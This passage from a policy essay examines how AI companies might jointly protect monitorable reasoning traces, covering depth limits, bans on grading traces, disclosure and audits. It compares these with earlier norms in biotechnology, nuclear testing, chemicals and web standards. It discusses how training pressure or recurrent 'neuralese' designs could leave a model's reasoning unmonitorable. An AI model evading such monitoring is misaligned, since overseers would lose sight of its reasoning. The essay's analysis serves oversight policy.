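Greenblatt pointed out another gap. A low depth today was consistent with a design that had a "dial" OpenAI could turn up later. A company can't add layers to an ordinary model without more training, but some looped models can run more loops without it. The one that Geiping and colleagues built could make use of more loops than it had usually run in training. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* reports that other looped models perform worse when pushed past the number they trained with, and offers a guess that Astra uses three or four. A promise about depth should therefore cover the greatest depth at which a model works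 well, whatever its current setting.

Some of the strongest calls for a joint commitment came from inside OpenAI. Tomek Korbak wrote that the day a leading company trained an unmonitorable model at full scale would be one of the darkest in the current era of AI, and he wanted companies to commit to preventing it. Carroll wanted them to agree on shared limits for monitorability. Jasmine Wang, another co-author of the position paper, called for a commitment across companies to avoid neuralese. These proposals overlap but would lead to different rules. Monitorability limits would have applied to Astra, while a ban on neuralese would probably have allowed it.

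Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI who had since joined OpenAI, concluded instead that people were judging complicated technical claims on social media with almost no reliable information. He argued that online communities form taboos and then panic at anything resembling a breach. People don't settle arguments about a listed company's finances on social media, because the company has audited accounts. Ball wanted legislation that would let independent experts examine design decisions and report candidly to the government and the public.

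Ball is right that the evidence was poor. Most of those who raised the alarm were reacting to an article based partly on an anonymous source. Still, the taboo was useful because it pushed OpenAI's chief scientist to disclose a fact about the architecture within hours, when no auditor could have demanded it. Auditors also need rules that someone else has written, as accountants have, and for reasoning traces the industry has so far had little more than the taboo. Replacing the taboo with audits before those rules exist would remove the pressure to disclose without giving auditors a standard to apply.

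### Who acted as policy entrepreneur

Greenblatt fits Kingdon's description best. He co-wrote the 2025 position paper, investigated the attack and helped lead the criticism of Astra. On 10 September, about a week after the first reports, he and his colleagues at Redwood Research published their detailed proposal for disclosure, which was unusually fast for advocates.

He did not control any company's decisions, though. Pachocki had more influence, and Daniel Kokotajlo publicly asked him to lead work on an industry standard. But Pachocki was also defending his own company's model. In *An Alien Mind*, he argued that companies' voluntary safety policies should become widely mandated standards that auditors or governments could enforce. This goes further than OpenAI's formal promises, but it doesn't specify a standard for traces. Korbak, perhaps the most persistent advocate inside OpenAI, had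 left before the company published its 10 November study.

A different proposal succeeded. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that in mid-September, after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a dire warning, Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk all said that AI development needed to slow down. Amodei proposed giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", including offices, badges and laptops. Anthropic committed to this on its own, and Altman said OpenAI would follow.

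The Information's *Inside the AI Industry's Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reported that the talks on a standards body had begun before Amodei's appeal, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported OpenAI's confirmation on 15 September. The White House accord followed two weeks later. Its main practical result so far is the promise to hire auditors.

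Kingdon's theory explains this fairly well. When the window opened, the winning proposal was one that its supporters had already prepared, that several rivals could accept, and that came from people who could commit their own companies. A limit on depth might require companies to give up a cheaper design, which audits don't.

The same events count against Kingdon's claim that the streams are largely independent. A small group of people measured the problem, drafted the solutions and, in some cases, ran the companies that would have to adopt them. The Next Web pointed out that people on both sides of the argument over Astra had co-written the 2025 warning. Robinson and Eller found a similar overlap among Texas school superintendents.

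The overlap helped because nobody had to explain the problem to Pachocki. But it also meant the person best placed to propose a limit on architecture was responsible for the model that had caused the alarm.

### Whether competition law prevents an agreement

Competition law makes some agreements between companies risky, but it is a poor excuse for doing nothing. Altman said that OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before working on safety. That is true of steps a company takes on its own, but it leaves open whether several companies could lawfully agree to avoid a technology.

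Such an agreement could raise prices, because customers would pay for the extra computation. American courts have also been unsympathetic to the argument that competition itself is dangerous. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected an association's defence that it had banned competitive bidding because low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required.

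An agreement to protect traces would have a better purpose than the carmakers' arrangement, which held back a public benefit. But a court might still ask why the companies had to restrict a technology together when they could have sought a law.

The risk depends largely on the form of the commitment. Publishing test results should raise few problems, as long as companies don't exchange confidential plans or prices. A common ban on grading traces is also fairly safe, because OpenAI's 2025 experiment suggests that companies would give up little. A joint limit on depth carries the most risk, because it restricts a design that could make products cheaper.

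Companies could reduce the risk by each making a separate public promise, or by adopting a standard from an independent body with an open process. Either would weaken the agreement a little, because a company can withdraw more easily if it never agreed to anything with its rivals. Amodei's plan relied on the US government to help the companies coordinate, which might be the safest course if the government were willing.

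### What governments were prepared to do

President Trump's position shifted only slightly during the autumn. On 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, 2026). Two weeks later he hosted the companies at the White House and published the accord. In early November, Reuters reported that he didn't mind guardrails as long as the United States stayed well placed against China (*Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026).

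These statements are compatible if Trump accepts safety measures that companies choose and opposes those that a regulator imposes. Duball likewise concluded after the accord that the United States would stick to self-regulation. A voluntary commitment on traces could fit that policy. The White House would be an obstacle in the third row of the example, where only a law would work.

Congress will be more receptive from January 2027, when Democrats take control of both houses after winning the November midterms. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. According to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), strong legislation has become much more likely, although Trump would still have to sign it. Transformer also found little sign that AI decided votes outside some local races.

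Candidates campaigned on jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. A new majority elected on those issues has little reason to start with reasoning traces. Hearings could still help, even if no bill followed, because a committee can require a company to testify under oath about Astra's depth. That testimony would give the public better information than a social media post.

The talks with China have produced less. After a summit in September, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that the two governments would hold regular discussions and set up a channel for AI incidents. Trump said when he met Xi Jinping again in November that they had agreed on the need for joint guardrails, but Catherine Thorbecke noted in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump gave no details. No public account of the talks mentions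 monitorability.

Amodei thought the most feasible agreement with China would ban a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. He thought joint testing before release would be harder to agree on, and a limit on the speed of self-improving AI harder still. A rule on reasoning traces would probably be about as hard to agree on as joint testing.

One practical advantage of a depth limit would be that anyone can calculate a published model's depth without an inspection, as Redwood Research did for DeepSeek's models. Many leading Chinese developers publish their models, but neither country could check the other's unpublished models this way.

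The European Union depends less on a policy window opening suddenly, because its law is already in force. To apply that law to reasoning traces, officials would have to raise the subject with each company or add it to a revised code. The British government's AI Security Institute instead publishes figures on how monitorability is changing, which gives advocates the kind of regular indicator that Kingdon thought drew officials' attention.

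### Which of Kingdon's conditions were met by December

Falling test scores and AISI's December warning have helped specialists recognise the problem. Davies and Bearman describe "significant consensus" among leading developers and researchers that readable traces are valuable and under threat. Most politicians and voters worry about AI for other reasons, so advocates still have to connect those worries to reasoning traces.

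The policy stream contains many proposals but no consensus. The Frontier Model Forum's published norm is too weak to bind anyone. Specialists are divided among a depth limit, a gate and disclosure, and some oppose building policy around traces at all. Clinton's health plan ran into a similar difficulty. Disclosure has the best chance of uniting the specialists, because those who disagree about the remedy mostly want the same evidence.

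The politics stream favoured voluntary measures in September, and the companies and the White House used the opportunity for audits. Herweg, Huß and Zohlnhöfer describe two rounds, the first to win serious attention and the second to produce a decision. The protection of traces got partway through the first round and never reached the second.

The accord may now work against a commitment to monitorability. Kingdon observed that policy windows close when people feel they have dealt with a problem, and six companies can point to a signed document with deadlines. The standards for internal controls, which Stan reports are due by 31 January 2027, could still include the clause on graders suggested earlier. Until then, an advocate would need only the support of the people drafting each company's standards, not a new law, another summit or a joint agreement.

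## Three earlier norms: recombinant DNA, nuclear testing and chemical safety

Promises to protect reasoning traces are too new to show whether they will last, but older promises about risky technology offer some evidence. In the 1970s biologists paused certain genetic experiments, and a government funder then issued rules for them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons for almost three years, then started again. Chemical companies have kept up a safety programme since the late 1980s, though studies have found little sign that it reduced pollution.

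Three hand-picked cases can suggest causes but can't prove them. These norms are well known partly because they succeeded or failed conspicuously, and others probably lapsed without anyone writing about them. The cases also differ in many ways. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King warn of a related mistake: inferring what an institution does from the problem it might have solved, without checking conditions before and after it began. The six questions set out earlier, about the problem, the rule, its burden, the visibility of breaches, punishment and legal force, are most useful here for finding rival explanations.

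### The pause on recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA is genetic material that scientists make by joining pieces from different organisms. Concern about its safety began in 1971 over experiments planned in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford University (Yi, 2025). Janet Mertz, a graduate student, had proposed putting DNA from SV40, a tumour virus, into bacteria. Robert Pollack, a colleague at Cold Spring Harbor, worried that the tumour genes might get into E. coli, the standard laboratory bacterium, which also lives in the human gut. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* explains that Berg held off because he couldn't be certain his staff were safe.

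Other laboratories went ahead, and by the summer of 1973 Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and others had built a plasmid (a small piece of DNA that bacteria copy) with a gene for resistance to the antibiotic tetracycline and put it into E. coli, where it worked. Scientists at a conference that year asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards, and the academy turned to Berg.

In July 1974, Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in the journal *Science*, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1974). They asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment:

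- making plasmids that would give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to produce toxins, that those bacteria didn't already have
- joining DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself in bacteria

The request was narrower than the field-wide halt it is remembered as. For experiments with other animal DNA, Berg and colleagues asked only that scientists weigh their plans carefully. They also asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to set up a committee to study the hazards and write guidelines, and called for an international meeting early the next year. They had almost no data, and said their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

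Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine everyone observed the pause. Rivals had several reasons to comply. Cohen and Boyer had both signed the letter, so competitors who paused could see that the leaders of the field were pausing too. Breaking the pause would also have brought little reward, because academic scientists get credit for experiments by publishing them, and publishing a forbidden experiment would have revealed the violation. The pause was also expected to end, and laboratories could continue most of their other work. A few worthwhile experiments would be delayed, and the signatories accepted that scientists might have to abandon some altogether.

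The international meeting took place in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California. About 150 scientists attended, along with lawyers and 16 journalists. After four days the scientists concluded, though not unanimously, that the research should go ahead under strict guidelines.

### From a promise to a condition of funding

NIH issued its guidelines in the summer of 1976, less than two years after the letter. They matched each kind of experiment to levels of physical and biological containment. Physical containment ranged from ordinary laboratory practice (P1) to airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on the way out (P4). At the middle level of biological containment, scientists had to use E. coli so weakened that on average only one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. At the highest, they also had to confirm this by feeding the bacteria to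 animals. Researchers could therefore look up what an experiment required, but engineers can't look up what a company's "aim" to avoid "strong" pressure on a trace requires.

NIH paid for the vast majority of recombinant DNA projects in the United States and could withhold money from a laboratory that ignored the rules. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* notes that NIH also had the scientific standing to write them. Other federal agencies that supported such research adopted the same guidelines.

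The guidelines didn't bind private companies that took no federal money. Members of Congress introduced bills to extend the rules to industry, but none passed. Johnson's 1982 briefing for Congress, *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, reports that most companies chose to follow them anyway. Some states and cities made their own rules. On the day NIH released its guidelines, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a heated televised meeting about a ban that would have stopped the research at both Harvard and MIT (Xconomy, *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"*, 2015). The guidelines covered only accidents, explaining how to keep organisms inside the laboratory, and didn't address deliberate misuse such as making a weapon.

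The rules included a procedure for changing them, and NIH used it often. As laboratories gained experience with engineered bacteria and the feared dangers did not appear, NIH revised the rules, first with a major revision in December 1978 and then about every three months. By around 1982, it had handed most of the remaining oversight to local institutions. This precedent is useful in considering Korbak and colleagues' worry that a firm commitment on traces could block better safety methods. The biologists' rules were firm enough to name particular experiments, but NIH still loosened them as the evidence improved, without anyone having to break them first.

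The pause did well on five of the six questions. It was weak on the first because nobody had seen or measured any harm. NIH's control of funding seems to have decided the outcome, since it turned a request from eleven scientists into something laboratories needed to obey.

But the norm may have lasted because it never became very hard to keep. The danger turned out to be small, NIH relaxed the rules within a few years, and biotechnology became a large business only afterwards. In support of this explanation, scientists observed the pause before any funding conditions existed, and most companies followed the guidelines without depending on NIH grants. Fear of legislation may also have helped, and Katja Grace considers that risk as one factor in her case study of Asilomar. Funding better explains why university scientists kept building expensive containment laboratories after the first alarm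 had passed.

AI developers lack the two main conditions that supported the biologists' pause. No single funder pays for AI research, and a company can profit from a training method without publishing it. But like the pause, a ban on grading traces would require little sacrifice.

### The nuclear test moratorium

By the late 1950s, open-air nuclear tests were spreading radioactive fallout around the world. On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing if the United States and Britain did the same while the three negotiated a treaty. *Working with the Adversary* (2023), a study by the American defence research organisation CNA, notes that many hurried tests followed in the seven months before the moratorium began. A commitment on AI designs might set off a similar rush if it were announced well before it took effect, with companies starting to train models that it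 would soon prohibit.

Talks opened in Geneva at the end of October 1958 and testing stopped soon afterwards, although the governments hadn't agreed on how to verify this. The United States wanted inspections, while the Soviet Union wanted to sign a treaty first and work out verification later. According to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, Soviet leaders feared that inspectors would spy and discover how greatly Moscow had exaggerated its number of deliverable weapons. AI companies' worry about trade secrets is a milder version of the same problem.

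The negotiators made some progress on detection. Time's *Test Ban Chronology* records that in July 1959 the Soviet Union accepted ten Western technical proposals for detecting tests at high altitude. In February 1960 the United States offered a treaty in phases, beginning with a ban on tests in the atmosphere, and the Soviet Union refused. In May, Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane over their territory, and the talks collapsed for the rest of Eisenhower's presidency.

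The moratorium lasted more than a year after the talks ended. It also held after France, which had never joined, conducted its first nuclear test in February 1960, as the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* recounts. The French test evidently didn't give either superpower enough reason to resume testing. An informal promise can therefore hold for a while even when an outsider ignores it, provided the outsider is well behind the participants. AI developers would probably react differently if a close competitor stayed out of a commitment on reasoning traces.

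The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961, shortly after East Germany began building the Berlin Wall. The United States followed about two weeks later, according to the Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty*. In October the Soviet Union exploded a 50-megaton bomb that a bomber could carry, according to ADST (2016), an archive of diplomats' recollections.

The Soviet Union left the moratorium openly, so inspectors wouldn't have prevented it. The National Security Archive (2003) attributes the end of the moratorium to pressure for testing on both sides of the Cold War. The problem had been visible and the rule was very simple, but the military disadvantage of restraint grew with each year that new weapon designs went untested. The only punishment for leaving was that the other side would leave as well. The promise was informal, so a government that wanted to resume testing had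 no treaty to withdraw from.

### Why the 1963 treaty left out underground tests

The United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty on 5 August 1963, after trying for years to ban all tests. It prohibited nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, under water and in outer space. Underground testing remained legal, and the superpowers continued it for decades.

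Verification explains much of this compromise. A country can detect an explosion in the open air from far away, for example by collecting radioactive debris that drifts across its borders. A small underground explosion is much harder to identify at a distance, because on a seismometer it can look like an earthquake. The Americans and British therefore wanted inspectors on the ground, while the Soviet Union would accept a ban only without a verification regime, as ADST describes. The negotiators avoided having to settle this dispute by leaving out underground tests.

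A good rival explanation is that open-air tests were also the ones that spread fallout, which was what the public objected to. The Atomic Archive credits concern about fallout with forcing the negotiations, and the treaty also forbids underground explosions that spread radioactive debris beyond the testing country's borders. Politics had changed too. Salem Press, a reference publisher, argues that the political will for an agreement emerged only in the early 1960s. Both sides had also just seen, in the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, how close they could come to war.

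The two explanations are hard to separate because fallout both caused the harm and revealed who had caused it. Fallout and the missile crisis probably better explain the timing, while detection better explains which tests the treaty covered, since the governments had set out to ban every test and had argued for years about inspections.

Negotiators of a commitment on reasoning traces will also be tempted to cover only what outsiders can check. They might drop a ban on training against traces and keep a depth limit, which is easier to verify. The agreement could last, as the 1963 treaty has, but companies could keep to the depth limit and still damage traces through training, much as the superpowers moved their tests underground. That move reduced fallout, but training against traces would do just as much damage where outsiders couldn't see it.

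### Responsible Care after Bhopal

In 1984 a leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. It damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry, because most people didn't distinguish one company from another. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%.

Canada's chemical producers' association had already introduced a solution, a programme called Responsible Care. The main American association, now the American Chemistry Council, adopted it in 1988 or 1989 (accounts differ) and made participation a condition of membership. Companies had to accept ten principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices on matters such as pollution, worker safety and emergency planning.

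The codes prescribed practices but set no targets for results. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying an amount. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), point out that a company could comply by redesigning its production or by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes but had never done so.

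### What King and Lenox measured

One theory was that members of such a programme would learn from one another and put pressure on laggards, so their pollution would fall faster than other companies'. The opposing theory was that poor performers would join to improve their reputations and then make little effort.

King and Lenox tested this with the Toxic Release Inventory, a public register to which American factories must report their emissions of toxic chemicals. Their data covered 3,606 chemical plants belonging to about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. The programme included 130 of these companies in 1990 and 160 by 1996. Members were usually large and together owned about a third of the plants.

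A pound of one chemical can be far more dangerous than a pound of another, so the researchers weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity:

plant's emissions = Σ (pounds of each chemical ÷ that chemical's reporting threshold)

The threshold is the size of accidental spill that triggers emergency action under federal law. It is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counts 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. The researchers then estimated how much a plant of a given size would normally emit in its branch of the industry that year. Each plant's score was the gap between its actual and expected emissions, and a company's score was the average for its plants, with larger plants given more weight. A company improved if its score fell from one year to the next.

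Members polluted more than comparable non-members to begin with. King and Lenox compared rates of improvement in two ways. The first compared members with non-members, adjusting for differences such as size and current emissions. The second compared each company or plant with itself over time, which removes any permanent difference between companies but can detect an effect only from the few that joined or left. The table gives the estimated effect of membership on yearly improvement, which is negative where members improved more slowly.

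| | Members against non-members | Each compared with itself over time |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | −0.045 (statistically significant) | −0.070 (not significant) |
| Plants | −0.021 (statistically significant) | −0.009 (not significant) |

All four estimates are negative, and none suggests that the programme helped. The evidence that members did worse is weaker, because it disappears in the stricter comparison, and King and Lenox advise caution about it. Even the significant estimate for companies is small, about a ninth of the typical year-to-year variation in a company's score.

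They also compared the years before and after the programme began. From 1990, the yearly improvement in total emissions was about 11 percentage points better than before for non-members, but only about 2 points better for members. They suggest this may be because the programme led the public and campaigners to focus on companies outside it. The industry's emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so an association looking only at its own members could easily have credited the programme with their progress.

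Later researchers questioned the method but mostly confirmed the result. In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger objected that companies choose whether to join, so members may differ from non-members in ways the data don't show. They also distrusted the production figures King and Lenox had used to estimate plant size in earlier years, because a factory whose output fell by 20% might report the change as 0.8, 8 or 80. To account for companies choosing to join, they predicted membership partly from conditions at a company's other plants, such as strict local regulation, which might lead the company to join without directly affecting the plant under study. They still found no reduction in pollution intensity on average. In several versions of the analysis, members' toxic air pollution was 7 to 9% higher relative to plant size.

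The same two researchers found better results on accidents in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013). They estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69.3%. When they instead matched members with similar non-members, the estimate was 0.66, or about 15% from the same starting rate. The size of the effect is therefore very uncertain, but both estimates suggest that membership reduced accidents. A plausible reason for the better results is that an accident costs the company a great deal, whereas routine emissions may cost it little. If so, AI companies may keep promises about traces more readily where monitoring catches faults that would embarrass them than where the harm would fall on other people.

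The programme also seems to have protected the industry's reputation. Barnett and King found that an accident at one chemical company harmed other companies more after a major crisis, and less once the programme existed. The industry could therefore benefit from the programme even if members' pollution fell no faster.

### What outside certification added

King and Lenox blamed the lack of penalties and suggested that the chemical industry needed "informed outsiders" to impose them. They contrasted the industry's program with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which American nuclear companies set up after the Three Mile Island accident. The institute could rely on a government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. It twice passed its findings to the commission, which in one case ordered a plant to shut down.

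The chemical association had already begun to tighten its programme. According to Nash's *Industry Codes of Practice*, it introduced optional outside verification in 1994, and in 1996 began giving a board committee the names of companies that were falling behind. Some reportedly resigned from the association under the pressure. In 2000 it decided to rank all 191 members on parts of their performance and circulate the ranking among them.

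In 2002 it went further and made certification by independent auditors compulsory. Debra Phillips, who managed the programme, said this was because performance had levelled off in some areas, outsiders were calling for independent oversight, and the law had caught up with many of the programme's requirements. In 1988, 87% of the requirements went beyond what regulations demanded, but by 2002 only 25% did. King wrote in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that the industry had resisted the study's findings at first and then responded constructively.

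Certification began in 2005, and all members had to complete it by the end of 2007. Certification was one of the things critics had said was missing, but two studies detected no effect from it. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019) compared 821 member and non-member plants from 1996 to 2010 and detected no difference in emissions that certification could explain. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied 1,136 plants over the same years and found no significant effect on accidents.

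The most likely reason is that auditors checked companies' management systems rather than their emissions. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) explains that a company had to show that it had a system for setting environmental goals and working towards them, but didn't have to reach a particular level of emissions. An auditor could certify a company's system even if its goals were modest.

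These results are evidence against the idea that the lack of an outside check decided the outcome. The rule itself is a better candidate. It set no limit on how much a company could pollute, so nobody could point to a breach, and companies could choose how much to spend on complying. The results don't rule out King and Lenox's explanation, though, because King and Lenox recommended serious penalties as well as auditors, and the programme added only the auditors. Certification may also have come too late to matter, after regulations already required most of the programme's practices.

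Responsible Care was in a strong position on the first of the six questions, because there had been a notorious disaster and a public register measured emissions every year. The programme has also lasted for more than 35 years. In February 2026 the American Chemistry Council (2026) and its Canadian counterpart renewed their agreement on it, and the Canadians adopted the American model of certification. A norm can evidently last this long partly because it requires so little.

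The AI companies that signed the White House accord of September 2026 are writing standards for their auditors. Like the chemical codes, these standards could require companies to follow a process without requiring them to achieve a particular result.

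## Three norms in computing: Do Not Track, robots.txt and AI developers' safety promises

The software industry also has voluntary norms, and the companies that follow them can change their products as quickly as AI developers can. In 2011 browsers began sending websites a signal called Do Not Track, but hardly any sites acted on it. Since 1994 websites have used a text file called robots.txt to list what automated programs should leave alone, and the main search engines have followed it for decades. AI developers began promising in 2023 to hold back models they can't make safe, but they have since weakened some of those promises.

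### Do Not Track

When a browser requests a web page, it also sends a few lines of technical information. Do Not Track added a line, "DNT: 1", which meant that the user didn't want companies to track them across websites. This took browser makers very little work. According to the technology news site LWN, Internet Explorer had the setting by March 2011, Safari by April and Chrome by November 2012. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes many of the web's technical standards, set up a working group in September 2011 to specify the signal and what a website should do when it received one.

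The group argued for years about what counted as tracking. When someone reads an article on a newspaper's site, the newspaper and any advertising network with code on the page can both record the visit, and the network can link it to the same person's visits to other sites. Advertisers were fairly willing to stop choosing advertisements by browsing history, but they wanted to keep collecting the data for purposes such as market research. Privacy advocates thought the collection itself was the harm. Under the advertisers' version, a user who turned the signal on would see less relevant advertisements, but companies would still collect just as much data about them.

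The group eventually defined tracking as collecting data about a person's activity "across multiple distinct contexts", or using that data outside the context it came from. A context is roughly a set of sites under the same control. W3C's *Tracking Compliance and Scope* (2019) describes its rules as practices to which a server "may claim adherence", so a company that never claimed adherence could ignore them.

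Microsoft made the dispute worse in 2012 by announcing that Internet Explorer 10 would send the signal by default. Advertisers could tolerate a signal that only a few users sent. As an invented example, if 10% of users turn it on and an untargeted advertisement earns half as much as a targeted one, a site that honours the signal loses 5% of its advertising revenue. If a browser with 30% of the market then sends the signal for all its users, the share of users sending it rises to 37% and the loss to 18.5%.

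The default also gave opponents a respectable reason to ignore the signal. Roy Fielding, who was helping write the standard, altered the Apache web server to disregard the signal when it came from Internet Explorer 10. Apache ran about 60% of websites, according to The Register's *Apache man disables Internet Explorer 10 privacy setting* (2012). IAPP (2012), an association of privacy professionals, quoted Fielding as saying, "The only reason DNT exists is to express a non-default option." Yahoo also refused to recognise the browser's default signal. Fielding had a point, since the signal was supposed to express a person's choice. But few people change their settings, so a signal that companies respect only while few people send it can't protect many people.

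The Digital Advertising Alliance, the main American industry group, left the talks in September 2013. W3C's chief executive promised to continue "with renewed momentum", according to Consumer Watchdog's *Web Standards Group Plans To Continue Do-Not-Track Effort*, but Peter Swire, who had just stepped down as co-chairman, was doubtful. The W3C group then polled its members on whether to carry on. Consumer Watchdog reported that two of the three co-chairmen would have preferred to finish a basic tool first and return to the other issues later.

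W3C closed the group on 17 January 2019. The notice to members (xueyuan, 2019), quoted by LWN, explained that there had not been "sufficient deployment". Members still disagreed about who was to blame. In a mailing-list exchange involving Seltzer, a draft statement said that too few W3C members had been willing to implement the standard, while a comment on the draft suggested that too few websites had been willing. The comment seems fairer, because the browser makers had done their part years earlier.

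Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who took part in the talks, thought Do Not Track could have succeeded only if the advertising industry had stood to lose something by failing to agree. Secure Privacy, a company that sells consent software, quotes this view and adds that Congress never gave the Federal Trade Commission power to enforce the signal. In 2012, the digital rights network EDRi expected the commission to be able to fine advertisers who ignored an agreed standard. But the commission can use its power over deceptive claims only against companies that break a promise, and most websites never promised to honor the signal.

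Browser makers also found a method that didn't depend on anyone's cooperation. Safari began restricting trackers directly in 2017, and Apple removed Do Not Track in 2019, partly because the setting could help advertisers recognise a user.

### The same signal with a law behind it

Global Privacy Control, which a group of browser makers, publishers and researchers launched in 2020, works in almost the same way as Do Not Track. The browser sends a single line with each request. The difference is that California already gave residents a legal right to stop businesses selling or sharing their personal data, and its regulators decided that this signal was a valid way to use that right. IDESG's *Do Not Track* records that California told businesses in July 2021 to honour the signal immediately.

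In August 2022 the cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle claims by California, including a claim that it had ignored the signal. Three states began a joint investigation of other businesses in September 2025, and about a dozen states now require companies to honour such signals. From January 2027, California will also require browsers to offer one.

The law settled both disputes that had damaged Do Not Track. Statutes define "sell" and "share", so companies can't insist on a more convenient definition. Some privacy-focused browsers send the new signal by default, and California treats choosing such a browser as opting out. But like the 1963 test ban treaty, the version with legal force covers less than its original supporters wanted. A newspaper can still record what its own readers do, provided it doesn't sell or share the data.

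California's legislature passed its privacy law for reasons other than saving Do Not Track, and the designers of Global Privacy Control then wrote their signal to fit that law, so the new signal did not quite rescue the older norm. Supporters of Do Not Track had waited most of a decade for a law, but the advertising industry had no need to compromise while none was coming.

### Why robots.txt lasted

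Martijn Koster, who ran an early index of the web, proposed robots.txt in 1994 because badly written crawlers were overloading servers. A crawler is a program that visits pages automatically and copies what it finds. Before it starts, it is supposed to fetch the site's robots.txt file, which lists the pages that particular crawlers, or all crawlers, should avoid. A site owner can ask every crawler to stay away completely with two lines of text.

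A robots.txt file can't stop a crawler. The formal internet standard, which dates only from 2022, states that the rules are not a form of access authorisation. Yet the large search engines followed them for decades. They lost little by skipping pages whose owners didn't want them found, and they needed the goodwill of the sites they indexed. The sites wanted visitors, so most welcomed search crawlers anyway. A site could also spot a crawler that ignored the rules in its logs and block it.

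Not everyone followed robots.txt. Programs that harvested email addresses ignored it from the start. Even a respected organisation departed from the norm once it had a good reason to want the blocked pages. In 2017 the Internet Archive, a non-profit library of old web pages, said it was moving away from following robots.txt files because instructions meant for search engines did not suit an archive.

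### Crawling for AI

AI developers have a stronger reason than search engines to collect pages that site owners want to keep from crawlers. More text may improve a model, whereas a search engine loses little by leaving out such a page. The site gets few visitors in return when a chatbot uses its articles to answer a question. A refusal may also come too late, since changing robots.txt doesn't remove a page from existing training sets.

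Many owners did refuse once they understood this. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026), a study of start-ups' websites, reviews the earlier measurements. Richard Fletcher of the Reuters Institute found that about half of the most-used news sites in ten countries blocked OpenAI's crawler at the end of 2023. An audit of the sites behind widely used training datasets found that restrictions rose rapidly during 2023 and 2024, and that sites restricted OpenAI more often than other developers. Later work found that the surge had slowed, and that a small but growing number of sites explicitly invited AI crawlers.

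These figures measure what site owners request, and two experiments tested whether crawlers comply. For *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2024), researchers built two websites, one that disallowed all crawlers and one that disallowed AI crawlers by name, and monitored them from September 2024 to March 2025. They also prompted AI assistants to visit the sites, including 23 crawlers that outside developers had built for use with chatbots. The largest companies' crawlers mostly obeyed, but most of the outside developers' crawlers did not.

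*Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025) describes a test on a real institution's websites, which 130 openly identified bots visited over 40 days. The researchers replaced a permissive robots.txt file with three stricter versions. One required bots to wait 30 seconds between pages, another limited them to a small part of the site, and the strictest barred most bots from the whole site. A slow bot might wait 30 seconds anyway, so the researchers compared each bot's behaviour with its behaviour under the permissive file. Compliance fell as the rules became stricter, and AI search crawlers rarely checked the file.

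This is some of the best evidence in these cases that a norm's burden affects compliance, because the same bots faced different rules on the same sites. But it covers only one institution and only bots that identified themselves. Operators whose crawlers ignore the rules have an obvious reason to disguise them as ordinary browsers, so overall compliance may well be lower.

Website owners have responded by blocking AI crawlers as well as asking them to stay away. In 2025 Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large share of the web, began blocking AI crawlers by default on new customers' sites. It also introduced a line for robots.txt that specifies separately whether a site permits search, use in AI answers and AI training, and announced that it would add such a line to the files it manages. Adding the line on owners' behalf resembles Microsoft's 2012 default, since many owners will never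 have made the choice themselves. Cloudflare is in a much stronger position than Microsoft was, because it can block crawlers it catches ignoring the line.

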